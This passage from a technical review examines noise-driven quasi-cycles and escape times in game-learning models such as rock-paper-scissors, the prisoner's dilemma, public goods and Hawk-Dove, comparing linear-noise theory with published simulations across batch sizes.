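| Repeated prisoner's dilemma (Galla's 2011 paper) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1, 10 and larger | 1,000 | Reasonable at 10, poor at 1 |
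| Three-player public goods game (*Learning to play public good games*) | 0.1 | 0.005 | 1, 10, 100 | Over 100 | Approximate at 1, better for larger batches |
| Public goods game on a network (*Learning to play public good games*) | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10 | 500 | Good |

The verdicts in the last column come from plots of simulated points against the predicted curve. None of these papers gives a numerical measure of the error.

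### The one-shot games

In the prisoner's dilemma test, the players forget half of each attraction at every update, and the fixed point has 23% cooperation. Galla recorded how often each defection probability occurred. The widths of these distributions shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, and both the widths and the spectrum matched the predictions. Using the formulas above, we calculate that the defection probability has a standard deviation of $4.3/\sqrt N$ percentage points, which is 1.4 points at N = 10 and 0.14 at N = 1,000.

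This is a fairly easy test because the fluctuations are so small. There is also no cycle to predict, because the eigenvalues are real (about 0.41 and 0.59). The result supports the theory's predictions of fluctuation size but does not test its predictions of cycle frequency.

Rock-paper-scissors does test the frequency, since the theory predicts a peak at a period of 108 updates. Galla compared spectra at batch sizes of N = 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the predicted curve and found excellent agreement as long as the batch was large enough to justify the expansion. Even small batches seemed to be large enough in this game, though he expected the required size to depend on the number of actions. The agreement is unsurprising at N = 10, but at N = 1 the predicted standard deviation of each probability is 21 percentage points, which is large for an expansion that assumes small fluctuations.

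*Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* reports similar success for a learning rule called the lagging anchor. Each player keeps a running estimate of the opponent's strategy, moves in the direction that raises the expected payoff, and is pulled back towards an average of their own past strategies. The players update after every round. In matching pennies, the average spectrum from 1,000 runs of 16,384 rounds was very close to the prediction, and the prediction was similarly accurate for rock-paper-scissors. But the noise was weak even without batches, because the players learned slowly. With the parameters used, a single observation eventually moves a player's strategy by only about one percentage point.

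### Cooperation, defection and tit-for-tat

In Galla's 2011 paper, Alice and Bob choose between always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat, and each choice applies to ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat costs 0.8 per ten rounds. The average payoffs per round are:

| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
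| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.92 | 0.83 | 2.92 |

From these payoffs, with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, we calculate a stable fixed point at 31% always cooperate, 16% always defect and 52% tit-for-tat. Trajectories that start near it circle it about once every 227 updates. In the simulations with N = 10, the players kept cycling around the fixed point instead of settling there.

After Galla multiplied each spectrum by its batch size N, the spectra for moderate and large batches matched the predicted curve. The agreement was still reasonable at N = 10. At N = 1 the simulated spectrum didn't match the curve, and Galla concluded that the theory doesn't apply there.

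The batch rule also makes both players update at the same time, which real players have no reason to do. To test whether this matters, Galla let each player update independently with probability 1/10 after every round, using all the rounds since that player's last update. In 1,000 runs with β = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, the spectrum still had a peak away from zero frequency, so the cycles persisted. Galla didn't plot a predicted curve for this case, so we don't know how accurately the theory predicts their frequency.

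### Public goods games with an opt-out

In a public goods game, players choose whether to pay into a shared pot, which is multiplied and then divided equally among everyone taking part. *Learning to play public good games* adds the option of staying out for a fixed payment. A contribution costs 1, the pot is multiplied by 1.8, and staying out earns 0.5.

With three players, everyone earns 0.8 if all contribute, but a defector facing two contributors earns 1.2. If all three defect, they earn nothing, so staying out is better. If the other two stay out, a lone contributor earns 0.8, because the rules allow one person to play alone. The three actions therefore form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, although the payoffs aren't symmetric.

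The infinite-batch version behaves in three ways, depending on the memory loss λ. When three players start with the same strategy at β = 0.1, they spiral into a fixed point if λ = 0.001 and approach a limit cycle if λ = 0.0001. At λ = 10⁻⁷, the cycle runs along the edges of the strategy space, and each action in turn has nearly all the probability. The paper maps the boundary between the fixed point and the limit cycle for three, four and five players. Every stable fixed point it found was a spiral, which makes quasi-cycles possible.

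The simulations with noise used λ = 0.005, where the fixed point is stable. At a batch size of one, the theory matched the spectrum only roughly but still predicted the dominant frequency well. The match improved with larger batches. According to the paper, the batch size needed for a given accuracy rises as the parameters approach the boundary where the fixed point loses stability.

These spectra have two peaks, which lie further apart in larger groups. The symmetry between players can explain this. In a game with n players, let the complex number κ describe how one opponent's displacement affects a player. If all players have the same displacement, the effects of a player's n − 1 opponents add up, and the eigenvalue is $1-\lambda+(n-1)\beta\kappa$. If the displacements sum to zero, the total displacement of a player's opponents is minus the player's own, and the eigenvalue is $1-\lambda-\beta\kappa$.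 The two frequencies therefore differ by a factor of about n − 1. For three players with these parameters, we calculate periods of about 266 and 533 updates. With two players the frequencies coincide, so rock-paper-scissors has a single peak.

Larger groups also had smaller fluctuations. The paper suggests this is because having more players allows more possible payoffs between the highest and the lowest, so a single observation has less effect.

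The network version places one player at a hub, connected to players on a ring around it. With more neighbours, the hub player defected more and fluctuated more, while players on the ring stayed out more often and fluctuated less. The theory matched the spectra of both at a batch size of 10, so it doesn't require players to have identical positions.

### What goes wrong in small batches

One problem is that the noise in a small batch is far from Gaussian. A clear example is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a batch of one round, a case that Galla didn't report. Defecting earns Alice 2 more than cooperating if Bob cooperates, and 1 more if he defects. At λ = 0.5, she halves the difference between her attractions at every update and then adds 1 or 2. In the long run the difference stays between 2 and 4, so at β = 0.5 her probability of cooperating stays between 12% and 27%.

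The linear theory gives a Gaussian with a mean of 23% and a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. About a sixth of that distribution lies above 27%, which Alice's probability can never exceed. The true distribution is also skewed, because Bob defects about three quarters of the time, and jagged, because his last four moves determine her probability to within about one percentage point. The error from one of Bob's moves has a skewness of 1.3. For a batch of $N$ moves, the skewness falls as $1/\sqrt N$, to 0.4 for a batch of ten and 0.13 for a batch of a hundred.

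The predicted spectrum depends only on covariances, so skewed noise doesn't by itself change it. Larger errors in the spectrum come from the shape of the logit rule. The linear theory assumes that a given change in attractions always has the same effect on behaviour, but the probability of an action that Alice plays 1% of the time changes only about a twentieth as much as that of one she plays 30% of the time. Large fluctuations take the players into regions where their behaviour changes much less than the theory assumes.

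In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, solving the Lyapunov equation at N = 1 gives a standard deviation of 14 percentage points for the probability of always defecting, around a mean of 16%. A Gaussian with these values would put 13% of its weight below zero, although a probability cannot be negative. Galla also mapped where the players spent their time in 100 runs at β = 0.1. With small batches, they visited almost every mixture of the three strategies except those near the edge where tit-for-tat is absent. With larger batches, they stayed close to the deterministic fixed point or cycle.

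The lagging anchor algorithm gives the clearest evidence that large swings cause the errors. Its strategies can reach the edge of the strategy space, where the rule stops them from going further. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* uses the theory to predict the average payoff of two players who learn at different speeds. The predictions were accurate when the speeds were similar, but not when one player learned very slowly, because one player's strategy then moved far from equilibrium. Averaging ten observations per update brought the simulated payoffs closer to the predictions. Averaging reduces the noise without altering the deterministic dynamics, so the improvement points to the size of the swings as the cause.

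The same paper tested parameters for which the fixed point is unstable and the players spend most of their time near the edges. The predicted spectrum had the wrong shape, and the simulated one had extra sharp peaks like those of a square wave, but the predicted main peak was still in the right place. Cycle frequency thus seems to be the theory's most robust prediction, as it was in the public goods game.

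Noise can also shift the average strategy, which the linear theory leaves at the fixed point. Over a long run, the update rule requires Alice's average attractions to satisfy

$$\lambda\,\langle A_k\rangle = \sum_j a_{kj}\,\langle y_j\rangle$$

exactly, at any batch size. But because the logit rule is curved, her average probabilities differ from the probabilities that her average attractions would give. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma at N = 1, we estimate that the curvature alone would raise the average probability of always defecting by about 5 percentage points. The players then respond to the extra defection, and this cancels most of the change. What remains is a rise of about 1 point in always defecting and a fall of 1.3 points in always cooperating. The estimate keeps only the first correction, so it is rough at N = 1. The shift is proportional to 1/N and is therefore only about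 0.1 points at N = 10, which fits with Galla's finding that the average of many runs follows the deterministic rule closely at that batch size.

### Why rock-paper-scissors works at N = 1

At N = 1, the theory fails in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but does well in rock-paper-scissors. Both tests used the same β and λ, so the difference must come from the games themselves. The noise in attractions isn't much weaker in rock-paper-scissors. In scaled attractions (βA), the typical spread between two actions in that game is 1.1, the same as the spread between always defecting and always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma.

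The difference is the position of the fixed point. In rock-paper-scissors it is at the centre, where each action is as far as possible from zero probability. At N = 1, zero is 1.6 standard deviations below the mean for rock, compared with 1.1 for always defecting. Noise also can't shift the average strategy in rock-paper-scissors, because the game is symmetric between the three actions.

Near the centre the logit rule is quite close to linear, so the linear theory makes only modest errors even for large swings. Suppose chance raises Alice's attraction to rock by one standard deviation and lowers the other two equally. The linear theory gives her a 54% probability of playing rock, and the true value is 56%. With the opposite change, the linear theory gives 12% and the true value is 16%.

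Slow learning helps as well, because the 21-point spread builds up over dozens of updates. The sum of so many small errors is close to Gaussian even though each error takes one of only three values. But in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma at λ = 0.5, the players forget too quickly for this averaging to happen. Whether the noise is close to Gaussian therefore depends on how many rounds influence the players' current behaviour, not on the batch size alone.

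The theory shouldn't be exact at N = 1, though. To estimate the error, we can replace the slope of the logit rule at the fixed point with its average slope over the range that the players visit, and reduce the sampling noise to its average over the same range. Solving for a consistent spread gives the following:

| Batch size | Period, linear theory | Period, corrected | Standard deviation, linear theory | Standard deviation, corrected |
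|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 updates | About 124 | 21 points | About 17 |
| 10 | 108 updates | About 110 | 6.7 points | About 6.6 |

The corrected period at N = 1 is still inside the broad predicted peak, which is above half its height for periods from 94 to 126 updates. A shift of this size could be hard to see on a plot of the whole spectrum, but a careful measurement of the peak should find it. I therefore take the good agreement at N = 1 to mean that the theory is accurate to perhaps 15% in frequency and somewhat less accurate in amplitude.

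### When noise changes the outcome

In some cases the theory fails because the players don't stay near any fixed point it could describe. Galla simulated the repeated prisoner's dilemma with β = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, so the players learned slowly and forgot even more slowly. He ran 400 simulations of 100,000 steps at each batch size and averaged the strategies over the second half of each run. With large batches, the players mostly defected, as the deterministic rule predicts. With small batches, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy.

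The noise strength β/N is 0.01 at N = 1, the same as in the N = 10 test at β = 0.1, where the theory did reasonably well. The difference is that the mixed fixed point is now unstable. We find it at about 10% always defect, and small displacements from it grow because there is so little forgetting. The only stable state is almost pure defection, and an expansion around that state can't predict a population of tit-for-tat players.

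Galla doesn't isolate the mechanism, but compares the effect to a finding in evolutionary models, where selection can favour tit-for-tat in a finite population even though an infinite one ends up defecting. The payoffs suggest why noise might help. Tit-for-tat earns 0.17 less than defection against a defector and 1.52 more against another tit-for-tat player. If Bob never cooperates unconditionally, tit-for-tat is the better choice for Alice once he plays it more than about 10% of the time, so sampling error doesn't have to move the players very far before tit-for-tat earns more than defection.

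Tit-for-tat's dominance in small batches could be a long-lasting phase that would end in defection if the simulations ran longer. At this λ the half-life of memory is about 6,900 updates, so the second half of each run covers only about seven half-lives. Defection is also very hard to leave, because against a constant defector the probability of tit-for-tat eventually falls to about one in 24 million and sampling error practically disappears.

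Noise also favours cooperation under a different learning rule. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, simulated two learners who remember the previous round and usually choose the action with the highest estimated value. The cooperative outcome is "win-stay, lose-shift", a strategy that cooperates after both players made the same choice and defects otherwise. With deterministic learning, at most 40–50% of random starting points led to this outcome. With noisy learning from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, more than 80% of 1,000 runs reached it. The two settings differed, but the noisy simulations used a higher learning rate, which makes cooperation less likely in the deterministic model.

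Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that noise dislodges learners from the other strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift. This happens even with batches of thousands of rounds, whereas ten were enough for the linear theory in most of the tests above. A likely reason is that these learners, unlike those using the logit rule, switch abruptly when one action's estimated value overtakes another's, so a small error near that point can change their behaviour completely. A batch size that makes the linear theory accurate for Alice and Bob therefore can't be carried over to other learning rules.

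### What simulating the model can't test

All these simulations build in the learning rule's assumptions, so they can't show whether those assumptions are wrong. For example, Goll and colleagues simulated two ordinary Q-learners, which update only the action they just played, in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The batch model predicts that the learners converge within a few hundred steps. In one run, the real algorithm stayed in a temporary state for about 70,000 steps and then began to oscillate indefinitely. In another, the learners seemed to have settled on cooperation, which lasted about two million steps before collapsing. Someone who simulated only the batch model with large batches would have found agreement with the theory and drawn the wrong conclusion about the algorithm.

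The assumption most likely to matter for human players is that they give full weight to the payoffs of actions they didn't choose. Galla relaxed it in simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma at N = 1, with the other parameters roughly in line with estimates from experiments. The cycles persisted when the weight was somewhat below one, but disappeared below a threshold that seemed to depend on the other parameters. When the weight was near zero, the players could settle on a single action. Camerer and Ho's estimates of the weight for real players were generally around 0.5, and Galla doesn't say whether that is above or below the threshold.

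## Simulation and theory near the stability threshold

Batches of ten were large enough in Galla's rock-paper-scissors test partly because the players forgot quickly. At β = 0.1, he used λ = 0.01, six times the stability threshold of 0.00167. As λ approaches the threshold, sampling errors take longer to fade, and the swings that the linear noise approximation predicts grow without limit.

### The batch size that the linear theory needs

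With its square multiplied out, the earlier formula for the variance of one action's probability in rock-paper-scissors is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{2\beta^2/27}{N\left[2\lambda-\lambda^2-\beta^2/3\right]}$$

At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.002, the numerator is 0.000741 and the bracket is 0.003996 − 0.003333 = 0.000663. The standard deviation is therefore $1.06/\sqrt N$, five times its value at λ = 0.01. A probability with a mean of one third cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47, so the prediction is impossible for batches of five or fewer (N ≤ 5).

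A reasonable working rule is to keep the standard deviation below a third of the distance from the fixed point to the edge of the strategy space, where one action has zero probability. That distance is 1/3, so the limit is 1/9, or 11 percentage points. Solving for the batch size gives

$$N = \frac{6\beta^2}{2\lambda-\lambda^2-\beta^2/3} \approx \frac{3\beta^2}{\lambda-\lambda_c}$$

where the approximation holds for small β near the threshold $\lambda_c$. The table uses β = 0.1.

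| Memory loss λ | Standard deviation times √N | Batch size needed | Quality factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 0.005 | 0.33 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 0.003 | 0.53 | 23 | 22 |
| 0.002 | 1.06 | 91 | 87 |
| 0.0018 | 1.68 | 228 | 219 |

At λ = 0.002 and N = 91, a cycle lasts about 9,900 rounds. *The Geometry of Quasi-Cycles* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure for predators and prey, comparing the size of the region in which the populations usually fluctuate with the distance to a boundary that matters for extinction.

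### What limits the swings at the threshold

Near a Hopf bifurcation, the state circles the fixed point quickly while the size of the circle changes slowly, so we can follow the amplitude R by itself. Without noise, its standard equation is

$$\dot R = gR - cR^3$$

The growth rate $g$ is negative when the fixed point is stable and positive when it is unstable. In rock-paper-scissors, $g$ is close to $\lambda_c-\lambda$. The linear theory keeps only the term $gR$. In the supercritical case, $c$ is positive, so the cubic term damps large oscillations even when $g$ is zero.

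Sampling error adds random displacements, with variance σ²/N per unit of time in each direction. Those along the line to the centre raise or lower R equally often. A displacement δ at right angles to that line always raises it, from R to $\sqrt{R^2+\delta^2}$, or about R + δ²/(2R). The noisy equation is therefore

$$dR = \Big(gR-cR^3+\frac{\sigma^2}{2NR}\Big)dt+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}\,dW$$

and its long-run probability density is

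$$p(R)\propto R\,\exp\!\Big[\frac{N}{\sigma^2}\Big(gR^2-\frac{cR^4}{2}\Big)\Big]$$

Well inside the stable region the cubic term hardly matters, and the mean of R² is σ²/(N|g|). This is the linear theory's result, with swings proportional to $N^{-1/2}$ that diverge as g goes to zero. At the threshold only the cubic term can balance the outward push from noise. Setting cR³ equal to σ²/(2NR) gives the most likely amplitude:

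$$R = \Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{2cN}\Big)^{1/4}$$

The swings are finite, but they shrink only as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving them takes a batch 16 times as large, compared with four times far from the threshold. The amplitude also has a typical spread of about half its most likely value at any $N$.

The linear and cubic terms are comparable when |g| is about $\sigma\sqrt{c/N}$. Larger batches therefore narrow the range of parameters where the linear theory fails, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. Equivalently, the batch size needed to keep the cubic term small grows as the inverse square of the distance to the threshold. This requirement is stricter than the edge rule above once λ is close enough to $\lambda_c$.

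*Dissipation and fluctuations of CMOS ring oscillators close to criticality* (Gopal, Esposito and Meibohm, 2025) derives the same amplitude equation for an electronic circuit that starts to oscillate above a critical voltage. (The density in the preprint is missing a square, but the results that follow from it are correct.) At the critical voltage, the simulated distribution of amplitudes matched the theory at every system size plotted.

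Aleandri and Dai Pra (2024) proved the scaling for a broad class of differential equations with weak noise in *Long time fluctuations at critical parameter of Hopf's bifurcation*. If the noise variance is proportional to 1/N, swings of size $N^{-1/4}$ develop over times of order $N^{1/2}$, and their amplitude follows an equation like the one above with g = 0. The theorem requires a supercritical bifurcation in which exactly one pair of eigenvalues reaches the stability boundary.

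### Games where the scaling can fail

Not every game has a positive c. In the ordinary replicator equation for rock-paper-scissors, the bifurcation is degenerate. With zero-sum payoffs, every orbit around the centre is closed, so no cubic term limits the swings. *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (Kuperman, 2026) adds a fitness term for populations in which rare types have trouble finding mates and common types suffer from crowding. The bifurcation is then subcritical if finding mates is fairly easy and supercritical if it is hard. In the subcritical case c is negative, so noise can carry the system past an unstable cycle, beyond which the swings keep growing.

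Mutation tends to make the threshold supercritical. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009) found stable oscillations below a critical mutation rate, and *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015) found supercritical thresholds for many patterns of mutation between the three strategies. Hommes and Ochea's *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics* (2012) showed that a population version of the logit rule can also produce stable limit cycles in three-strategy games.

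Alice and Bob don't meet the conditions of Aleandri and Dai Pra's theorem, because two pairs of eigenvalues cross the boundary together in their game, one for shared displacements and one for opposite ones. To find the sign of c for each, we can expand the logit rule to third order at the threshold. For small β, a swing of amplitude p in the probabilities changes per update by

$$\Delta p \approx -\tfrac{9}{16}\beta^2p^3\ \ \text{(shared)}, \qquad \Delta p \approx +\tfrac{9}{16}\beta^2p^3\ \ \text{(opposite)}$$

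The flattening of the logit curve shrinks the swings both when the players have the same strategy and when their displacements are opposite. The rule's second-order terms also distort the path, and when the displacements are opposite, this distortion enlarges the swings more than the flattening shrinks them. The bifurcation is therefore subcritical in that case and supercritical when the players have the same strategy.

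Each pattern also damps the other. By the same calculation, opposite swings grow at the threshold only if they are more than about 1.4 times as large as the shared swings. But sampling error excites both patterns equally, so such an imbalance will eventually arise by chance. The $N^{-1/4}$ scaling may therefore describe rock-paper-scissors for a while, with occasional episodes of much larger swings. Galla's published spectra for this game use λ = 0.01, which is too far from the threshold to test this.

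### Lagging anchors in matching pennies

*Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* contains the clearest simulation of the approach to a threshold. The players use the lagging anchor rule described earlier, which pulls each player's current strategy back toward an average of their own past strategies, called the anchor. They play matching pennies, so each player's strategy is a single number, the probability of playing heads.

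The paper compares two versions of the model that differ only in the weight players give each new observation when they revise their estimates of each other. The weight is 0.5 in one version and 0.05 in the other. In both, the learning rate is 0.005 and the two parameters that link the strategy to the anchor are 0.05. The smaller weight reduces the noise, but it also makes each player respond to older behaviour, and this delay makes the equilibrium unstable.

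We calculate from the paper's equations that at a weight of 0.5, a small displacement circles the equilibrium every 624 rounds and shrinks to 62% of its previous size each cycle. This is the stable case, in which the theory predicted the spectrum well. At a weight of 0.05, the period is 641 rounds and the displacement grows by a factor of 1.9 per cycle. In this unstable case, the theory correctly predicted only the position of the main peak. It could still do so because the change in weight turns decay into growth but barely changes the speed of rotation.

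The paper also varied the two anchor parameters and mapped the variance of one player's strategy. Far inside the stable region, theory and simulation gave similar values. Towards the boundary, the predicted variance diverged, while the simulated variance levelled off at a constant, mainly because the strategies could not leave their allowed range. Within that range the learning rule is linear, so it has no cubic term to produce the $N^{-1/4}$ scaling.

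Swings were smallest when the anchors moved slowly and pulled strongly. But if slow anchors start far from the equilibrium, the players take a long time to reach it. Anyone using this algorithm would therefore have to trade off small lasting swings against fast convergence.

The cycles can also give one player a positive average payoff if the players learn at different rates. In the unstable region, the player with the higher learning rate gains on average, with or without noise. This gain falls to zero at the stability boundary when there is no noise, but noise extends it into the stable region, apparently because the quasi-cycles there are large enough to reach the edges and resemble the limit cycle. A smaller gain remains well inside the stable region.

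### Beyond the threshold

Without forgetting, Alice and Bob's strategies in rock-paper-scissors drift towards the edges of strategy space even when their batches are infinite. Galla simulated this case at β = 0.1 and averaged the distance measure H over 1,000 runs. Finite batches made the outward drift faster.

The reason is the same inequality that explained the noise-free drift. In each update, Alice's H changes by $3\ln\sum_k x_k e^{\beta p_k}$, where $p_k$ is now the average payoff of action k in her sample, plus a term that on average cancels the corresponding term for Bob. The exponential curves upwards, so random errors in $p_k$ raise the average of the sum. At the centre, we calculate an average increase of about β²/N per player per update, or 0.001 for a batch of ten. The outward push from discrete steps is zero at the centre and grows with distance. For a batch of ten, it exceeds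 the push from noise when a typical deviation is about 15 percentage points.

Between λ = 0 and the threshold, players with the same strategy can instead follow a limit cycle. The cubic term above gives an amplitude of about $\tfrac43\sqrt{\lambda_c-\lambda}/\beta$ just below the threshold. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.0015, each probability would swing by about 17 percentage points on either side of one third. Because the fixed point is unstable here, we need to expand around the cycle instead.

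Boland, Galla and McKane (2008), in *How limit cycles and quasi-cycles are related in systems with intrinsic noise*, worked this out for the Brusselator, a simple model of an oscillating chemical reaction. They wrote the state as a point moving around the cycle plus a fluctuation of order $1/\sqrt N$, where N is the system size. The fluctuation obeys

$$\dot\xi = K(t)\,\xi + f(t)$$

where f is noise. This is the linear Langevin equation again, except that the matrix K and the noise strength now vary with the position on the cycle and repeat every period.

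Floquet theory analyzes such periodic equations by looking at the state once per period. The Floquet multipliers are the factors by which small displacements grow or shrink over one period, so they determine the stability of a cycle as the eigenvalues of J determine the stability of a fixed point. For learners who update in steps, the multipliers of a cycle that repeats exactly are the eigenvalues of the product of the Jacobians at its successive points.

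In a system without outside forcing, the multiplier for displacements along the cycle always equals one. A system that is slightly ahead on the cycle stays ahead, because nothing outside the system sets its timing. The other multipliers describe displacements across the cycle, and their magnitudes must be below one for the cycle to be stable. For one set of parameters of the Brusselator, Boland and colleagues' results imply that about 28% of a displacement across the cycle remains after one trip around it.

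Fluctuations caused by noise therefore stay bounded across the cycle, while timing errors along it accumulate like a random walk, with variance that grows in proportion to time. *The effect of demographic stochasticity on predatory-prey oscillations* (Golmohammadi, Zarei and Grilli, 2023) similarly describes the timing of a predator-prey cycle as Brownian motion of an angle.

This drift complicates tests of the theory. With N = 100,000, the timing error in the Brusselator was about 0.2 time units, or 3% of a period, after 200 time units. That was enough to spoil the comparison between simulated and predicted fluctuations across the cycle. Boland and colleagues solved the problem by measuring each simulated state from the nearest point on the cycle instead of from the point predicted for that time. If the variance of the timing error keeps growing at the same rate, the error would reach a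 sixth of a period after roughly 800 cycles, or after about eight cycles with N = 1,000.

Noise can also sustain quasi-cycles around a limit cycle. Boland, Galla and McKane (2009) studied this in *Limit cycles, complex Floquet multipliers and intrinsic noise*. When the multipliers are complex, a displaced trajectory spirals back onto the cycle, and noise sustains a second oscillation around it, usually at a different frequency. An unforced system with only two variables can't have these quasi-cycles, because one multiplier is 1 and the other must be real. Two-player rock-paper-scissors has four independent probabilities, so it can have complex multipliers.

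### Telling a quasi-cycle from a noisy limit cycle

A quasi-cycle turns into a limit cycle gradually. In the Brusselator, the quasi-cycle's frequency approaches that of the new limit cycle as the parameters approach the threshold, so near the threshold we can't tell the two apart by frequency. Regularity doesn't reliably distinguish them either. In the linear theory, the rock-paper-scissors quasi-cycle has a quality factor of 87 at λ = 0.002, and someone who saw 20 such cycles would probably take them for a limit cycle.

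A better test is to look at where the system spends its time, which Pineda-Krch, Blok and colleagues (2007) did for predators and prey in *A tale of two cycles*. Noise around a stable fixed point produces a cloud that is densest at the centre, while a limit cycle produces a ring with a sparse middle. The density has to be plotted in the plane of two probabilities, because a histogram of the amplitude R always falls to zero at R = 0, even for a quasi-cycle. It does so because p(R) includes a factor R to account for small circles covering less area than large ones.

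Close to the threshold, the ring fills in. According to the amplitude equation, the density at its centre is $e^{-Ng^2/(2c\sigma^2)}$ times the density on the ring, so a dip is clear only if N is large compared with $2c\sigma^2/g^2$. A related check is the ratio of the amplitude's standard deviation to its mean, which is 52% for a quasi-cycle in the linear theory, 42% at a supercritical threshold, and falls towards zero for a limit cycle as N grows.

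If the experimenter can change the batch size, the evidence becomes much stronger, because the different types of cycle respond differently:

| | Quasi-cycle far from threshold | Supercritical threshold | Limit cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | Falls as $N^{-1/2}$ | Falls as $N^{-1/4}$ | Approaches a fixed size |
| Updates before the rhythm is lost | Independent of N | Grows as $N^{1/2}$ | Grows as N |
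| Density in the middle | Highest | Nearly flat | Lowest |

The row on rhythm follows from the drift in timing, which is faster for small cycles because the same displacement covers a larger angle. Gopal and colleagues confirmed both the $N^{1/2}$ and the $N$ scaling in simulations of their circuits, where $N$ is the number of elementary charges rather than the batch size.

The power spectrum is weaker evidence. A limit cycle that isn't perfectly sinusoidal has extra peaks at multiples of its main frequency, which the linear theory of quasi-cycles doesn't predict. But Boland and colleagues' 2008 simulations showed such peaks slightly before the threshold, where the fixed point was still stable. The peaks probably indicate that the swings are large enough for nonlinear terms to matter, whichever type of cycle produces them.

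All of these tests are easier in simulations, where the players' probabilities can be recorded directly. With real players, we see only moves and have to estimate the probabilities from a stretch of play. At N = 1 and β = 0.1, a quarter of a cycle is about 27 rounds, and an estimate from 27 moves has a sampling error of about nine percentage points. An error that large could easily hide the rarely visited middle of a small limit cycle.

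## Escape from an equilibrium and switching between equilibria

Quasi-cycles keep Alice and Bob near a stable equilibrium most of the time, but an unusually misleading run of samples can move them far from it, sometimes to a different equilibrium. The escape time is the mean time that players who start exactly at a fixed point take to reach a given distance R from it.

### The time to leave a fixed point

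Consider a single displacement x that obeys the linear Langevin equation

$$\dot x = gx+\zeta$$

where g is the growth rate and the noise ζ adds variance σ²/N per unit of time. Let T(x) be the mean time left before x reaches R or −R. In a short time dt, x moves by gx dt on average and gains variance σ²dt/N, while the mean time left falls by dt. Expanding T to second order turns this statement into

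$$gx\,T'(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2N}T''(x)=-1,\qquad T(\pm R)=0$$

This is the backward Fokker-Planck equation. By symmetry T′(0) = 0, so multiplying by $e^{Ngx^2/\sigma^2}$ and integrating twice gives

$$T(0)=\frac{2N}{\sigma^2}\int_0^R dy\int_0^y dz\;e^{-Ng(y^2-z^2)/\sigma^2}$$

With $w=N|g|R^2/\sigma^2$, the results for large N are:

$$T\approx\frac{\ln w+1.96}{2g}\ \ (g>0),\qquad T=\frac{NR^2}{\sigma^2}\ \ (g=0),\qquad T\approx\frac{1}{2|g|}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{w}}\;e^{w}\ \ (g<0)$$

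If the fixed point is unstable, noise only has to produce a displacement of order $1/\sqrt N$, which then grows exponentially until it reaches R. This takes a time proportional to ln N. At a neutral fixed point, the displacement follows a random walk and takes a time proportional to N to reach R. At a stable one, x keeps returning to zero, so it reaches R only if an unlikely run of noise pushes it the whole distance. The exponent w is R² divided by twice the long-run variance of x, so a distance of five standard deviations gives an exponent of 12.5.

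Realpe-Gomez and colleagues derived the formula and applied it to two learners in the Hawk-Dove game. Two Hawks lose ½ each, two Doves earn ½ each, and a Hawk earns 1 against a Dove, who gets nothing. At the central fixed point, both players choose Hawk half the time. Without memory loss, players with identical strategies move toward this point, but any difference between their strategies grows. The relevant displacement is therefore $d=(x-y)/\sqrt2$, where x and y are the two players' probabilities of choosing Hawk.

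Its growth rate is β/4. Hawk earns ½ more than Dove against a Dove and ½ less against a Hawk, so the payoff difference at the centre has a variance of 1/4. The logit rule multiplies errors by β/4, which makes the noise variance per update β²/(64N). For β = 0.01, N = 100 and R = 0.1, w is 1,600 and the escape time is (7.38 + 1.96)/0.005, or about 1,870 updates. Doubling the batch size adds only 139 updates. Simulations at β = 0.01, averaged over 100 runs, agreed well with the formula.

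Memory loss lowers the growth rate to β/4 − λ. The next table shows how much this matters for β = 0.1 and R = 0.1. We calculate the table from the integral and give times in updates.

| Memory loss λ | Fixed point | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unstable | 94 | 108 | 122 |
| 0.025 | Neutral | 640 | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| 0.03 | Stable | 2,700 | 46,000 | 19 million |

Realpe-Gomez and colleagues also simulated two evolving populations of Hawks and Doves that play only against each other. The escape time again grew logarithmically with population size. In a single population that plays against itself, the escape time grew exponentially, because there is only one fraction of Hawks and so no difference between two groups that could grow.

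### How learners fixate

In biology, fixation is the takeover of a population by one type. Logit learners never drop an action completely, so Realpe-Gomez and colleagues count them as fixated once both probabilities of Hawk are within 0.00001 of zero or one. Without memory loss, Alice and Bob always fixated in the Hawk-Dove game, with one playing Hawk and the other Dove. Sampling error determined who became the Hawk. The mean time to fixation grew as ln N, like the escape time.

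Any memory loss prevents complete fixation. For λ between zero and β/4, the players settle into unequal mixed strategies instead. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, we calculate that one plays Hawk about 86% of the time and the other about 14%. Above β/4 they fluctuate around equal probabilities.

Realpe-Gomez and colleagues found that noise only broke the symmetry between the players, and the deterministic dynamics then led them to fixate. They observed the same pattern in a network game with ten players, where each player is linked to three others and wants to contribute only if none of them does. They found no case in which random drift alone caused fixation.

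### Escape in rock-paper-scissors

Near the centre of rock-paper-scissors, any displacement that grows also rotates, but the escape time scales with N in a similar way. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues started two learners at the centre with β = 0.1 and measured how long the vector of all six probabilities took to reach a distance of 0.1 from it. The mean escape time over 100 runs per setting grew more slowly than N below the stability threshold and faster than N above it. At the threshold, they fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.98, close to the expected value of one.

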